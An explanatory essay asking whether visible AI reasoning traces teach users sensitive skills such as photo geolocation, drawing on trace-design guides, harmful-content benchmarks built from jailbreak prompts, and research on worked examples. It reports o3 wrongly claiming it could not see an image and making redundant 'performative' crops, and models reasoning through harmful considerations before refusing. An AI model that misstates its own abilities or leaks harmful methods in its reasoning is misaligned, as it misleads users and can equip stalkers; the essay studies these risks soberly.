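# Do visible AI reasoning traces teach users sensitive skills?

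## What would it mean for a reasoning trace to teach a skill?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that an AI model produces while it works towards an answer. Many chatbots and coding tools display some version of it next to the answer, often with a log of the searches and commands the model ran, so users can see part of the method as well as the result. This is harmless for most tasks, but it matters more for sensitive skills, which have legitimate uses and can also do serious harm. One example is finding flaws in software, which engineers do to repair them and intruders do to break in. Others are working out where someone took a photograph and planning laboratory work in biology. People who watch a model do these tasks may learn to do them alone, or may only get an answer.

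### What the user can see

A reasoning model generates its working before its answer. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) explains that developers train the model to put its working into a scratchpad at the start of its response. Special markers separate the scratchpad from the answer so that ordinary software can send the two parts to different places. In the scratchpad, the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops the paths that fail, according to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide to its Claude models. The working can be far longer than the answer. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's equivalent guide, gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a sample usage record from that guide, reasoning accounts for 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens the model produced.

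An agent is a model that can act by calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave an early account of how a model can combine reasoning and acting. The model writes some reasoning, takes an action, receives the result and reasons again. The paper's model looked things up through a simple interface to Wikipedia. Anthropic's guide gives an even simpler example, in which a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model reasons, sends a request to a weather tool, gets back the temperature and a report of clear skies, and writes one sentence for the user.

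A raw trace is the working exactly as the model wrote it, and few users of commercial models ever see one. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 models from their launch in September 2024 (Willison, *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, 2024). Anthropic showed raw traces with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) explains why. No setting in Anthropic's programming interface now returns a raw trace. Developers can instead request a summarised trace, a shorter account written by a second model, partly to prevent misuse. The newest Claude models hide even this summary by default. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so nobody can withhold its raw trace.

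The tool-use trace is the record of an agent's searches, commands, code and results. Hiding the reasoning does not necessarily hide this record. Usually the developer's program carries out each tool call, so it receives the call in readable form even when the reasoning is blank. The application determines whether the end user also sees the call.

These kinds of text differ in how much of the method they show. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a coding agent has to find out why a login test fails after an hour. The agent's status line gives the cause, an expired credential that the software never renews, and names the file the agent will edit. It doesn't show how the agent found the cause, which is in the reasoning or in the list of files it opened.

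### A result, a fact and a technique

Another example in the same guide is harmless, so it can be examined in full. A user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, the largest whole number that divides both. The summarised trace is a few lines long. The model divides 1,071 by 462, which leaves a remainder of 147, then divides 462 by 147, which leaves 21. Dividing 147 by 21 leaves no remainder, so the answer is 21.

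A user can learn three things from this. The first is the answer, 21, which solves only this problem. The second is that a procedure called the Euclidean algorithm exists for such problems, which tells the user what to look up. The third is the technique itself, which is to keep dividing the previous divisor by the remainder until the remainder is zero. Only a user who has learned the technique can take a new pair, such as 1,260 and 735, and work out without a computer that their greatest common divisor is 105.

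The answer in Anthropic's example also names the algorithm and starts to explain it, so a reader who never opened the trace could still have learned the method. The trace's effect is therefore only what readers learn from it beyond what the answer teaches them. Comparing people who have AI with people who don't cannot isolate that effect.

With sensitive skills, someone who has only a result must return to the model for each new target, which gives the company another chance to refuse or notice a pattern. Someone who has learned the technique can apply it to new targets without the model. Results aren't safe either, since locating even one photograph for a stalker is unacceptable, but the remedies are different.

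Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that the main barrier for an untrained person in biology is often skill rather than knowledge of facts. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words and which people mostly gain by practice. Because a trace consists of words, there is reason to expect it to teach less at the laboratory bench than in arithmetic. However, Romero-Severson and colleagues don't rule out that AI can pass on tacit knowledge, and they regard this as something to measure.

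### Performance, learning and uplift

Psychologists have long distinguished how well people do during practice from what they retain. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support long-term retention and transfer. Transfer means using a method on a case that differs from the one where the person learned it. They define performance as temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge, measurable during practice or just after it.

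People can perform well without learning much, and they can also learn without showing it. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) points out that a student who crams the night before a test can do well and remember little later. Soderstrom and Bjork give the example of a newcomer who takes the bus to work every day and learns the route by watching, which nobody would discover until the newcomer has to drive. They also describe a 1954 experiment in which young children searched among objects for a key to a box. When later asked to find other objects that had been there during the search, the children found them faster than objects they had not come across. This is modest evidence that people learn things they were not trying to learn, though remembering where an object lay is much simpler than remembering a procedure.

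When people work with AI, their performance partly reflects what the AI did, so measuring what they learned requires a test they take without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, some with AI and some without. All of them then took tests without AI, immediately afterward and again a week later. Access to AI raised scores, and a smaller gain remained after a week. The gain lasted among students who had used the AI as a tutor but faded among those who had let it write for them. The experiment compared access to AI with no access, so it doesn't show what a trace would add, but the same two tests could be used to find out whether a trace teaches a skill.

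Studies like this usually report an effect size, written d or g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Take an invented trial in which people who saw traces average 65 points on an unaided test, people who saw only answers average 60, and the standard deviation in each group is 10. Then

d = (65 − 60) / 10 = 0.5.

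By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 puts the average trace reader ahead of about 69 per cent of the answer-only group. The same five points would give a d of only 0.2 if the standard deviation were 25. (The g version adds a correction for small samples.)

The meaning of an effect size depends on what the test measured. Yan and colleagues discuss a pooled analysis of 69 studies that set out to examine ChatGPT's effect on student learning and reported a large effect (g = 0.7). They judge that this figure probably reflects immediate success at the task. In an experiment they also cite, students gave better feedback on classmates' work with AI assistance, but the improvement shrank when the assistance stopped.

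Research on dangerous uses of AI measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with other resources. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift for harmful tasks as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is people's performance with the AI and H is their performance without it. If people with a model complete six stages of a task on average and people with ordinary web search complete three, U is 2. If people without the model can do nothing at all, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign of a new capability. Even infinite uplift doesn't show that people learned anything, because they may be unable to do the task again once the model is gone.

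They recommend that a trial include at least people working alone, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-only runs help show whether participants contributed anything or just passed along the AI's output. To detect learning, a trial would also need a group of people who used the AI earlier and no longer have it.

The term "uplift" can be misleading. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 researchers with experience of human uplift studies for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the name a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends the neutral term "treatment effect" and notes that OpenAI has rarely used "uplift", and then to mean gains between model versions. Romero-Severson and colleagues reserve "real uplift" for practical ability as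 opposed to knowledge, but the people in their trial could still consult ChatGPT while they worked.

### Two intuitions and five conditions

Apprenticeship gives one common-sense reason to think that traces teach. People have long learned trades by watching someone skilled, and *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (Collins, Brown and Holum, 1991) proposed bringing this approach into the classroom by making thinking visible. Schools already use a similar method, the worked example, which shows a problem with its full step-by-step solution. A trace looks much like an expert thinking aloud, and it is available at any hour and on any subject. But in the apprenticeship the paper describes, the master also helps the learner do the work, while a trace on its own only shows how the work is done.

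The other intuition is that people skip the working and take the answer. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 could get answers without working through the problems, and learned less as a result. *Generativism* (2026) reports that they did 17 per cent worse on a later exam without AI than students who had practised without it. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) tested a tool that lays out a model's reasoning for inspection. Some participants saw no need to look at the steps, but most said they would want to check the reasoning if the advice concerned their own lives.

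Both intuitions describe real behaviour, though each may be right about different people. A trace teaches a skill only if five conditions all hold, and the claim is easier to assess if we check each one separately.

1. The trace contains the technique. Some traces contain none: when OpenAI's guide asks a model for the capital of France, the summary mostly remarks that the question is simple and a short reply will do. On sensitive subjects the useful passage may be missing, since Anthropic planned even in 2025 to hide the rare stretches of raw trace that contained potentially harmful material on topics such as cyber attacks. The technique need not be the one the model really used. Faithfulness, the extent to which a trace reflects what actually led the model to its answer, matters a great deal for monitoring a model, but a reader can learn a sound method from an unfaithful trace.

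2. A person can follow it. Raw traces include false starts, and Anthropic warned that some of the thoughts in them would be wrong or half-baked. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long traces repetitive and badly organised, and lost the thread where the model doubled back to correct itself. Success in distillation, the training of one model on the outputs or traces of another, does not establish that people can learn from the same text.

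3. The person attends to it. Readers tend to skim long text rather than go through it in order, as *ReTrace* (2025) notes from eye-tracking research, and a user who already has the answer has little reason to do even that.

4. The method transfers to a new case. Euclid's procedure works on any pair of positive whole numbers. Most sensitive skills are less obliging, and the learner has to recognise which method suits the next piece of software or the next photograph.

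5. It lasts after access ends. A test on the same afternoon cannot establish this; a test a week later, like the one Contractor and Reyes gave, begins to.

These five conditions are the standard for judging all the evidence that follows. A study that finds high uplift may not have tested any of them, and a study that finds people ignore traces is evidence only about the third. The most direct test would randomly assign novices to see either an answer with its trace or the answer alone, then weeks later give both groups a new problem to solve without AI.

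Even that trial could mislead if it reported only an average effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that an average near zero can conceal large effects in some subgroups. With sensitive skills, a small subgroup may be the one that matters, because a strongly motivated person will read the whole trace, try the method and come back with questions, while most users are content with the answer.

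## What does a trace show that the answer leaves out?

The first of the five conditions is that the trace contains the technique. Checking this means looking at what traces contain and how much of it a reader could reuse in a different case.

### The parts of a trace

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) split 1,260 traces on mathematics, science and debating questions into steps and labelled the purpose of each. AI models did most of the labelling, after human annotators had tried the scheme on 31 traces and agreed closely. The three main kinds of step are reasoning (a deduction or calculation), planning (a statement of what to do next) and reflection (a judgement on an earlier step). The scheme also labels links between steps, such as when a new plan replaces an abandoned one. QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, averaged about 456 steps per competition mathematics problem.

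An answer usually keeps the reasoning that worked and drops most of the planning, failed attempts and checks. Per trace, models checked a step midway through their work about 19 times and a finished answer about 6 times. When a model corrected itself midway, the new step was more likely to be right than the old one. Most of the faulty steps in the reasoning models' traces never fed into the final answer, so some of what an answer leaves out is wrong.

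A tool-use trace includes the output of each command, so the reader can see which tool the agent chose for each job and whether it worked. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) reviews research by Ceka and colleagues, who traced the decisions of five coding agents. They found two core activities: writing a test that reproduces the fault and locating the faulty code. An engineer could do both on almost any broken program.

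The trace also shows when the agent stopped, and the final answer alone rarely reveals whether that point was sensible. *FeatureArc* (2026), a test of coding agents, records whether each run ended after a successful check, without any check, or with a failure that the agent ignored. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) marks the step at which an agent had enough evidence, then examines what the agent did next. In one of its examples, an agent has repaired a program but cannot open the test files, so it should save the repair and report that it is unverified.

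Traces record poor judgement as well as good, though. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) points out that an agent can reach a correct result by an inefficient or fragile route. A learner who copies a successful run may therefore pick up a method that worked partly by luck.

Part of a trace belongs to a reusable technique if it would change what the reader does on a new case. The order of steps, the choice of tool, the checks and the reason for stopping can all do this. Clues do this only if the reader knows what they would mean in another case. A dead end is useful when the trace includes the reason for abandoning it, and otherwise it mostly takes up reading time. File names, coordinates and intermediate numbers apply only to the original case.

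### One photograph, worked through

In April 2025 the programmer Simon Willison took a photo from an outdoor table at a bar near his home in El Granada, California. It showed a bit of road, a nondescript house and some hills. He asked o3, then a new reasoning model from OpenAI, where it was taken. *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (Willison, 2025) includes parts of what ChatGPT displayed during the 6 minutes and 48 seconds the model worked.

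The model began its trace by wrongly stating that it could not see images and would have to rely on the file's metadata, the hidden information that a camera stores with a picture. Then it described the scene anyway: small houses, a white picket fence, a fire pit that suggested a café, olive trees and California poppies. It proposed the central Californian coast, perhaps Cambria or Morro Bay. To confirm the state, it wrote a few lines of code to crop and enlarge the number plate of a parked car. It concluded that the plate matched California's standard design, then cropped again to make sure. By the end it had made about 25 crops, which struck Willison as "a little performative".

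The model answered Cambria, about 200 miles from the right place. Its second guess, Half Moon Bay–El Granada, was correct. Cambria had appeared in the trace before the model cropped anything, so the long inspection seems to have done little to test that guess.

Much of what a novice could reuse was already in ChatGPT's answer. Along with those place names, it included a table of four groups of clues and what each suggested. The plate pointed to California, the plants and grey sky to the central coast, the pastel cottages to its small beach towns, and the low green hills to particular coastal ranges. Without the table, a reader would have learned two possible places for one photo and nothing about how to locate another.

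| Part of the method | In the displayed trace | In the final answer | Use on a new photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clues | Plate, plants, houses, hills | Much the same, with their meaning | Good, if the reader knows the local equivalents |
| Order of steps | Whole scene first, then the plate | Absent | Good |
| Tool choice | Code to crop and enlarge | Absent | Good, though any photo viewer can do it |
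| Dead ends | The claim that it could not see | Absent | None |
| Checks | A second look at the plate | A rival location | Good |
| Stopping | About 25 crops, then an answer | Absent | Little |

The trace mainly added fairly simple procedural steps. A company that hid this trace but left the answer unchanged would have kept little from a determined reader.

This skill also depends more on knowledge than on procedure. Willison (2025) quotes Sam Patterson, who competes at GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a street-level photo was taken. Patterson keeps a deck of flashcards "with hundreds of entries" on details such as road lines, power poles, bollards and number plates. Knowing to enlarge a plate is of little use to someone who can't recognise it. A trace supplies this knowledge one photo at a time, and the information is sometimes wrong. The model described California's standard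 plate as having red characters, but they are dark blue and only the state's name is red.

Patterson also played five rounds against o3, which narrowly won on points although he guessed better in three of them, according to Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (2025). Someone who learned from o3's traces would pick up decent clues but also poor habits of attention, judging by Patterson's comments quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*. He found most of its remarks about signs and road lines accurate or close to it, but it cropped images repeatedly for no reason, was distracted by advertising and was worse than a human player at judging what mattered.

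A trace sometimes omits the step from clue to conclusion. In Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a blogger gave o3 a picture of a featureless plain near the border of Texas and New Mexico. The model named the right region, but the blogger thought the displayed reasoning reached that answer on too little evidence. A photo of brown river water from the Mekong in Thailand produced a more instructive trace. The model ranked the Mekong only fourth because dams upstream now trap silt and have changed the colour of the lower river. Once it had the photo's date, 2008, it ranked the Mekong first, though it still picked a spot more than a thousand miles away. A reader could reuse the point about dams and silt, and could also learn to ask how old a photo is.

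The clearest account of method in that post is a long prompt that Kelsey Piper wrote for o3. It told the model to record what it saw before interpreting it, to keep considering several locations, and to state in advance what would rule out its leading guess. She reported that the prompt significantly improved o3's guesses. Unlike o3's traces, which each deal with a single photo, her instructions apply to any photo.

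Willison's record is limited as evidence about traces because he did not see the raw trace. A user's reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Is there a "thinking" message in gpt-o3 or gpt-o4-mini's response?* explains that developers could get a summary of o3's reasoning but not the reasoning itself. Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3 mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) reported that OpenAI had described a step in which the smaller o3-mini reviews its raw trace, removes unsafe content and simplifies complex ideas. Willison's readers therefore saw an edited account of the reasoning and, because the transcript he shared left out most of the code, only a fragment of the tool-use trace.

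Willison later found that o3 had access to his approximate location and knew that he was in Half Moon Bay. That may have helped it make its correct second guess, and a reader cannot learn it as a technique. He also got convincing answers for photos from Madagascar and Buenos Aires, so location access does not explain the whole ability. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) now notes that o3 is no longer available in ChatGPT. According to the same page, the model might make redundant tool calls and might try a different process each time it met the same problem. One trace is one sample of how a model works, and a reader cannot tell which of its steps were essential.

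### Harmful content behind a refusal

In Willison's case, the model complied, and its answer repeated much of the trace. But when a model refuses, its answer leaves out anything useful in the trace. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by giving about 41,000 prompts to each of 15 reasoning models. The prompts came from seven public collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

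Two AI judges scored every trace and every answer separately on twenty principles, among them physical harm, cybersecurity, privacy and misinformation. Scores ran from 1 (safe) to 5 (critical risk), and the researchers averaged the two judges. They counted a trace or an answer as unsafe if its worst score on any principle was 4 or more. This gives three kinds of failure:

- **Unsafe:** the trace and the answer are both unsafe.
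- **Leak:** the trace is unsafe but the answer is not.
- **Escape:** the answer is unsafe although the trace is not.

Leaks are the failures that matter most here, because hiding the trace would hide the harmful content. They were rare, occurring in 0.02 to 3.05 per cent of prompts, with a median of 0.24 per cent, or about 100 prompts in 41,000. Escapes occurred in 0.03 to 1.69 per cent.

| Model | Leak (%) | Escape (%) |
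|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.57 | 1.69 |
| Gemini-Pro-3.1 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The two highest leak rates belong to small open-weight models, whose traces nobody can hide. In six of the 15 models, escapes were more common than leaks. The figures for Claude are probably based on summaries, since Anthropic does not return raw traces. All 15 models are older than today's leading ones.

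Li and colleagues chart how often trace and answer were both unsafe but do not state the rates. Their later tests on three small models allow a rough estimate. On about 2,000 further prompts, the smallest DeepSeek model produced 551 unsafe traces and 587 unsafe answers. If it produced an unsafe trace with a safe answer about as rarely as in the main test, about 520 of the 551 unsafe traces came with an unsafe answer. Hiding the traces of a model like that would leave most of the dangerous material visible in its answers.

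In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a trace is harmful. They gave 19 reasoning models 1,128 harmful queries, balanced across six subjects and three levels of risk. GPT-4o then split each trace into short passages and labelled each one, for instance as a guess about the user's intent, a warning about rules or directly harmful content. The harmful share of the text ranged from 1.85 per cent for Qwen3-32B to 41.25 per cent for the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model, and was about 23 per cent for the full-size DeepSeek-R1.

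Those shares are much bigger than the leak rates because they include traces that led to harmful answers, and several of the models hardly ever refused. The smallest DeepSeek-R1 model gave no explicit refusal to 99 per cent of the queries. Gao and colleagues give no leak rate, but they report that models with more harmful text in their traces also gave riskier answers. The rank correlation was about 0.92, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order.

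### From harmful content to a usable method

Many of the principles in *Chain of Risk* have little to do with skill, so these numbers can't be read as the share of traces that teach a dangerous skill. Li and colleagues found the most risk in misinformation, legal compliance, discrimination, and physical and psychological harm. A hateful stereotype can score highly without teaching anyone to do anything. Where the scale does refer to instructions, it doesn't specify how difficult the task must be. Under physical harm, a 4 means step-by-step instructions, but the rubric's example is one sentence about hurting someone with a kitchen knife.

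The published cases vary just as much. In one leak, a model was asked for help with a poisoning and worked through several practical considerations before refusing, which is plainly dangerous if those considerations were accurate. In another, the request was about injuring a child. In the quoted trace, the model notes that this is illegal and then considers staging the scene with props. The answer, which was counted as safe, includes the same suggestion. It is hard to find any harmful technique in either the trace or the answer. The researchers cut operational details from their examples, so some traces may have contained more than these excerpts show.

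SafeRBench labels are broader still. Any direct response to the harmful request counts as harmful content, even a hypothetical one. For a query about how to divert a river without anyone noticing, GPT-4o labelled 27 per cent of the trace directly harmful, including a statement that secrecy would be nearly impossible on that scale and another that rivers are powerful. For a query about how criminals use email to rob bank accounts, 92 per cent of the trace counted as harmful. That trace reads as a list of well-known types of attack, and the model wrote that it lacked the technical specifics. A reader would get no procedure, only facts to look up, which could help someone who already has the training to use them.

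Gao and colleagues scored the feasibility of only the answers, from 0 for content that nobody could carry out to 3 for complete and workable instructions. The scale also doesn't measure whether the instructions are harmful, so a refusal that recommended talking openly with a friend earned a 3. Both studies compared AI judgements with human ones. Three people scored 80 samples for Li and colleagues and agreed with the AI judges about as well as they agreed with each other. In SafeRBench, GPT-4o's passage labels matched those of human annotators about 89 per cent of the time. These checks show that people and models recognise similar things as harmful, but neither study had specialists look for missing or mistaken steps in the traces, or had a novice use one.

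A leaked trace that ends in a refusal may also be a poor lesson because the reader has no answer to compare it with. When a model does answer, the reader can see which ideas it kept, and Lee and colleagues found that most of the faulty steps do not reach the answer. After a refusal, the reader has only a draft that mixes sound and unsound ideas, often with none of them tested. An agent's tool-use trace is more worrying because the output of each command shows whether the step worked. Both benchmarks scored written reasoning and answers, and Li and colleagues leave tool use to future work.

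## When do people learn from worked examples and from watching experts?

Even if a trace contains a sound technique, the reader has to understand it and apply it to another case. Psychologists began studying this problem long before reasoning models existed. They gave learners written solutions or demonstrations by skilled people, then tested what the learners could do alone.

### Studying a solution instead of searching for one

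In 1985 Sweller and Cooper compared two ways of learning algebra in five experiments. Some students studied worked examples alongside practice problems, while others spent the whole time solving problems, the way mathematics teachers had long assumed people learn to solve them. Matuschak summarises the fifth experiment in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving*. Both groups studied for the same amount of time, but on a later test of similar problems, the students who had seen examples took about half as long and made a fifth as many errors.

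The advantage didn't extend to problems that differed even modestly from the ones they had studied. To take an invented case, suppose a student reads a worked example that solves c(a + b) = f for a. Dividing both sides by c gives a + b = f/c, and subtracting b gives a = f/c − b. The student can now solve h(g + k) = m for g by taking the same two steps with new letters. But in c(a + b) = f + a the unknown appears on both sides, so the student must multiply out the bracket and gather the terms that contain a, and the worked example showed neither step.

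Sweller and Cooper concluded that novices know algebra as a limited number of schemas, mental patterns that link a type of problem to the moves that solve it. They thought people might need considerable practice on a wider range of problems before they could extract the general rules. A single reasoning trace shows only one problem, so reading it may not teach a user to solve other kinds.

The usual explanation for the benefit is cognitive load theory, which came after the 1985 paper. It starts from the fact that people can hold only a small amount of information in working memory at once. Someone who doesn't know the method has to search for it, typically by comparing the current state of the problem with the goal and looking for a move that narrows the gap. Likourezos and Kalyuga describe this as a heavy load for inexperienced people. The search may well produce the right answer, but it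 leaves little capacity for noticing the type of problem or why the moves worked. An example removes the search, so the learner can use that capacity to study the method.

### How much examples help, and whom

Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) screened 8,033 abstracts for *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* and kept 43 articles, which reported 55 studies and 181 effect sizes. The average effect was about medium (g = 0.48). Worked examples helped both when students were first acquiring a skill and when they were practising it.

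The effects behind that average vary widely. *A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same analysis with a slightly different set of studies, found an average of 0.43. Individual effects ranged from −1.80 to 4.66, and 41 of the 185 were negative. Chance differences between samples could explain only about 6 per cent of the variation, and none of the features the team tested at that stage, such as the students' school level, accounted for the rest. Some examples evidently teach far better than others, so an average can't predict how well an unusual kind, such as a reasoning trace, would teach.

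The figure of 0.48 also doesn't estimate how much a trace adds, because it comes from a different comparison. Adler's *Worked Examples* describes a typical experiment in which one group alternates between studying examples and solving problems while the other only solves problems. Both groups practise, but people who read a trace or only an answer may not. Trace readers might gain less than these students because they skip the practice, or they might show a bigger advantage because people who read only the answer never see a method or try to find one.

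Examples also become less useful as people gain skill. An experienced learner already has a schema for the problem and doesn't need the guidance, but still has to process it. *The Expertise Reversal Effect (2003)*, a summary of an influential paper, explains that this redundant information takes up working memory and can distract. At some point the learner does better by solving problems instead, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports that a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues found 60 relevant studies with almost 6,000 participants. The results are more mixed in mathematics. Adler reports that some of the studies Barbieri and colleagues reviewed found a larger benefit for students who knew less, some for students who knew more, and others found no difference.

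Teachers can adjust to growing skill by fading, or removing steps from successive examples. In the algebra case, a student would first read both steps of a solution, then complete a similar one with the last step missing, and finally solve a whole problem. The student does more of the work as the method becomes familiar and takes up less working memory. Filling in the missing steps also exposes gaps in understanding that the student might not have noticed while reading. By contrast, a user's tenth trace on the same kind of problem is likely to be as complete as the first, with no steps left to fill in.

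### Reading the steps and explaining them

One reader of a worked example may just follow the steps, while another works out why each step is there. Psychologists call the second habit self-explanation, and teachers often encourage it with prompts. Adler gives a typical one: "Why did they multiply the two probabilities?"

Evidence on these prompts looks contradictory. Barbieri and colleagues found that examples with prompts had a smaller benefit than examples without them. But a 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and four colleagues, reprinted in Bisra's thesis *Inducing self-explanation* (2020), found an average benefit of g = 0.55 from prompts across 69 comparisons and 5,917 people. The participants were studying texts, solving problems or working through examples in many subjects.

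The two analyses made different comparisons. Bisra compared people who received prompts with people who did a learning task without them. Barbieri and colleagues compared the size of the worked-example effect between studies with and without prompts. Studies with prompts may also have had younger students or harder material, so the prompts may not have caused the whole difference.

Some of the gap remains when Bisra's results are limited to worked examples, where the benefit was 0.36, compared with 0.79 for studying a text. The worked-example figure comes from only eight comparisons with 649 people, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.62. Differences between types of task were not statistically significant, so chance may explain the lower figure. But there is good reason to expect a smaller benefit, because a worked example already supplies part of the explanation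 and leaves less for the learner to add. Bisra found that prompts raised scores by 0.67 when the comparison group got no extra explanation but by only 0.35 when it got a written one, and that difference was significant.

Prompts may also backfire when learners know too little to answer them well. Learning and the Brain's *Using “Worked Examples” in Mathematics Instruction* reports that Barbieri's team suspected this, since students may have written poor explanations based on existing misconceptions. Most of the studies in Barbieri's analysis covered algebra and geometry in middle and high school, while 42 of Bisra's 69 comparisons involved undergraduates. But Bisra found no significant difference between education levels, so age alone probably doesn't explain why the results differ.

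Some of the apparent benefit of explaining may come from spending longer with the material. The average benefit was 0.72 in the 16 of Bisra's comparisons where the prompted group spent longer on the task, and 0.41 in the five where both groups took equally long. This difference wasn't significant either, and most studies didn't report times. Bisra also didn't analyse how long after the lesson each test took place, so we can't tell from the 0.55 whether the benefit lasts.

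Working out the reasons for a solution usually seems to help learners, but less when the solution already gives the reasons, and perhaps not at all when learners can't work them out correctly. A trace doesn't prompt readers to explain its steps, and Bisra notes that many learners don't explain things to themselves unless someone asks them to. Hefter and colleagues (2023) similarly describe deep engagement with explanations as scarce and hard to master, especially for people with little prior knowledge. A user who asks the model why it took each step in a trace is therefore unusual, and will probably learn more than one who only reads the trace.

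### Learning from an expert at work

A worked example usually shows a finished solution. Collins, Brown and Holum proposed that schools use cognitive apprenticeship, which also shows students the thinking behind the solution. An expert solving a problem in front of a class would say aloud what they noticed and why they chose one approach over another.

That demonstration, called modelling, is the first of six methods that Learning Theories' *Cognitive Apprenticeship (Collins et al.)* lists. In coaching, the expert watches the learner work and gives feedback. In scaffolding, the expert helps with the parts the learner can't yet manage and withdraws that help over time. In articulation, learners put their own reasoning into words, and in reflection, they compare it with an expert's. In exploration, they choose and tackle problems of their own.

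A trace offers modelling at most. A chatbot can provide some of the other methods if the user asks it to criticise an attempt or give a hint, but that teaching comes from the conversation and would continue if the company hid the trace. The argument that traces work as apprenticeship therefore depends on how much people learn from the demonstration alone.

Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, tested demonstration alone in six experiments with 2,225 people. They also surveyed 500 others, of whom about 72 per cent chose watching someone do a new skill as the most effective way to learn it, compared with 12 per cent who chose reading instructions.

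In three of the experiments, people watched a short video of a task either once or 20 times. The tasks were throwing a dart, doing the moonwalk, and playing a computer game in which players traced a maze on a track pad that reversed their movements. In the dart experiment, separate groups made predictions and threw the dart. In the other two, everyone made predictions and tried the task.

| Task and scale | Predicted, 1 viewing | Predicted, 20 viewings | Actual, 1 viewing | Actual, 20 viewings |
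|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dart throw (0–100 points) | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Moonwalk (rated 1–10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Mirror tracing (0–100%) | 56.4 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Repeated viewing raised predicted performance in all three tasks but did not significantly change actual performance in any of them. All three are motor skills, and video can't convey how the movements feel. The other experiments also used physical feats, pulling a tablecloth from under dishes and juggling bowling pins, but measured only how able people felt.

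In one of those experiments, Kardas and O'Brien cropped the tablecloth video for some people so that they could see the dishes but not the performer's hands. Watching 20 times made people feel they had learned more only when they could see the performer. The researchers inferred that viewers follow which steps to take and mistake this for being able to take them. That is plausible, but people rated their own learning, so the experiment doesn't show that they could have recalled the steps correctly. In the juggling experiment, holding the pins for a minute lowered people's estimates of how much they had learned, but writing out an explanation of the technique or reading the pins' dimensions did not.

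These results support a narrower claim than "people don't learn by watching". Everyone saw the video at least once, so the experiments measured what 19 more viewings added. People then had one immediate attempt at an unfamiliar task. Kardas and O'Brien suggest that people who watched many times might improve faster once they start practising, but the experiments didn't test this. They also didn't test mental skills, where knowing the steps may be most of what a person needs. For example, someone who has learned Euclid's procedure only has to do some division to use it.

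Watching also raised people's confidence more than reading did. In the first experiment, 1,003 people rated their chances at the tablecloth trick on a scale from 1 to 7. Extended viewing raised the average from 3.1 to 3.9, while spending a minute with written instructions instead of five seconds raised it only from 3.0 to 3.1. A written trace might therefore create less false confidence than a video. But Kardas and O'Brien thought that very vivid written tutorials might have an effect similar to watching, and an agent's tool-use trace could be closer to a video if the user watches each command and result appear.

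Practice seems to be a good way to correct overconfidence. Adler cites a few studies in which worked examples made students less overconfident. In the two listed, schoolchildren solved a problem after studying an example, which gave them a chance to discover what they hadn't understood.

### How a trace compares with a good example

A model generates a raw trace while working toward an answer, so the trace differs from a worked example that a teacher designs for a learner. The research suggests these differences will matter for learning.

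| Feature | Good worked example | Typical trace |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Short enough to follow in one sitting | Up to hundreds of steps if raw, often a few lines if summarised |
| Errors | None, or marked and explained | Unmarked false starts, some of which the model later corrects |
| Selection of steps | The steps that carry the method | Everything the model wrote, or what a second model kept |
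| Prior knowledge | Suits a known group of learners | Depends on the task, whoever is reading |
| Practice afterwards | A similar problem to solve | None unless the user seeks it out |

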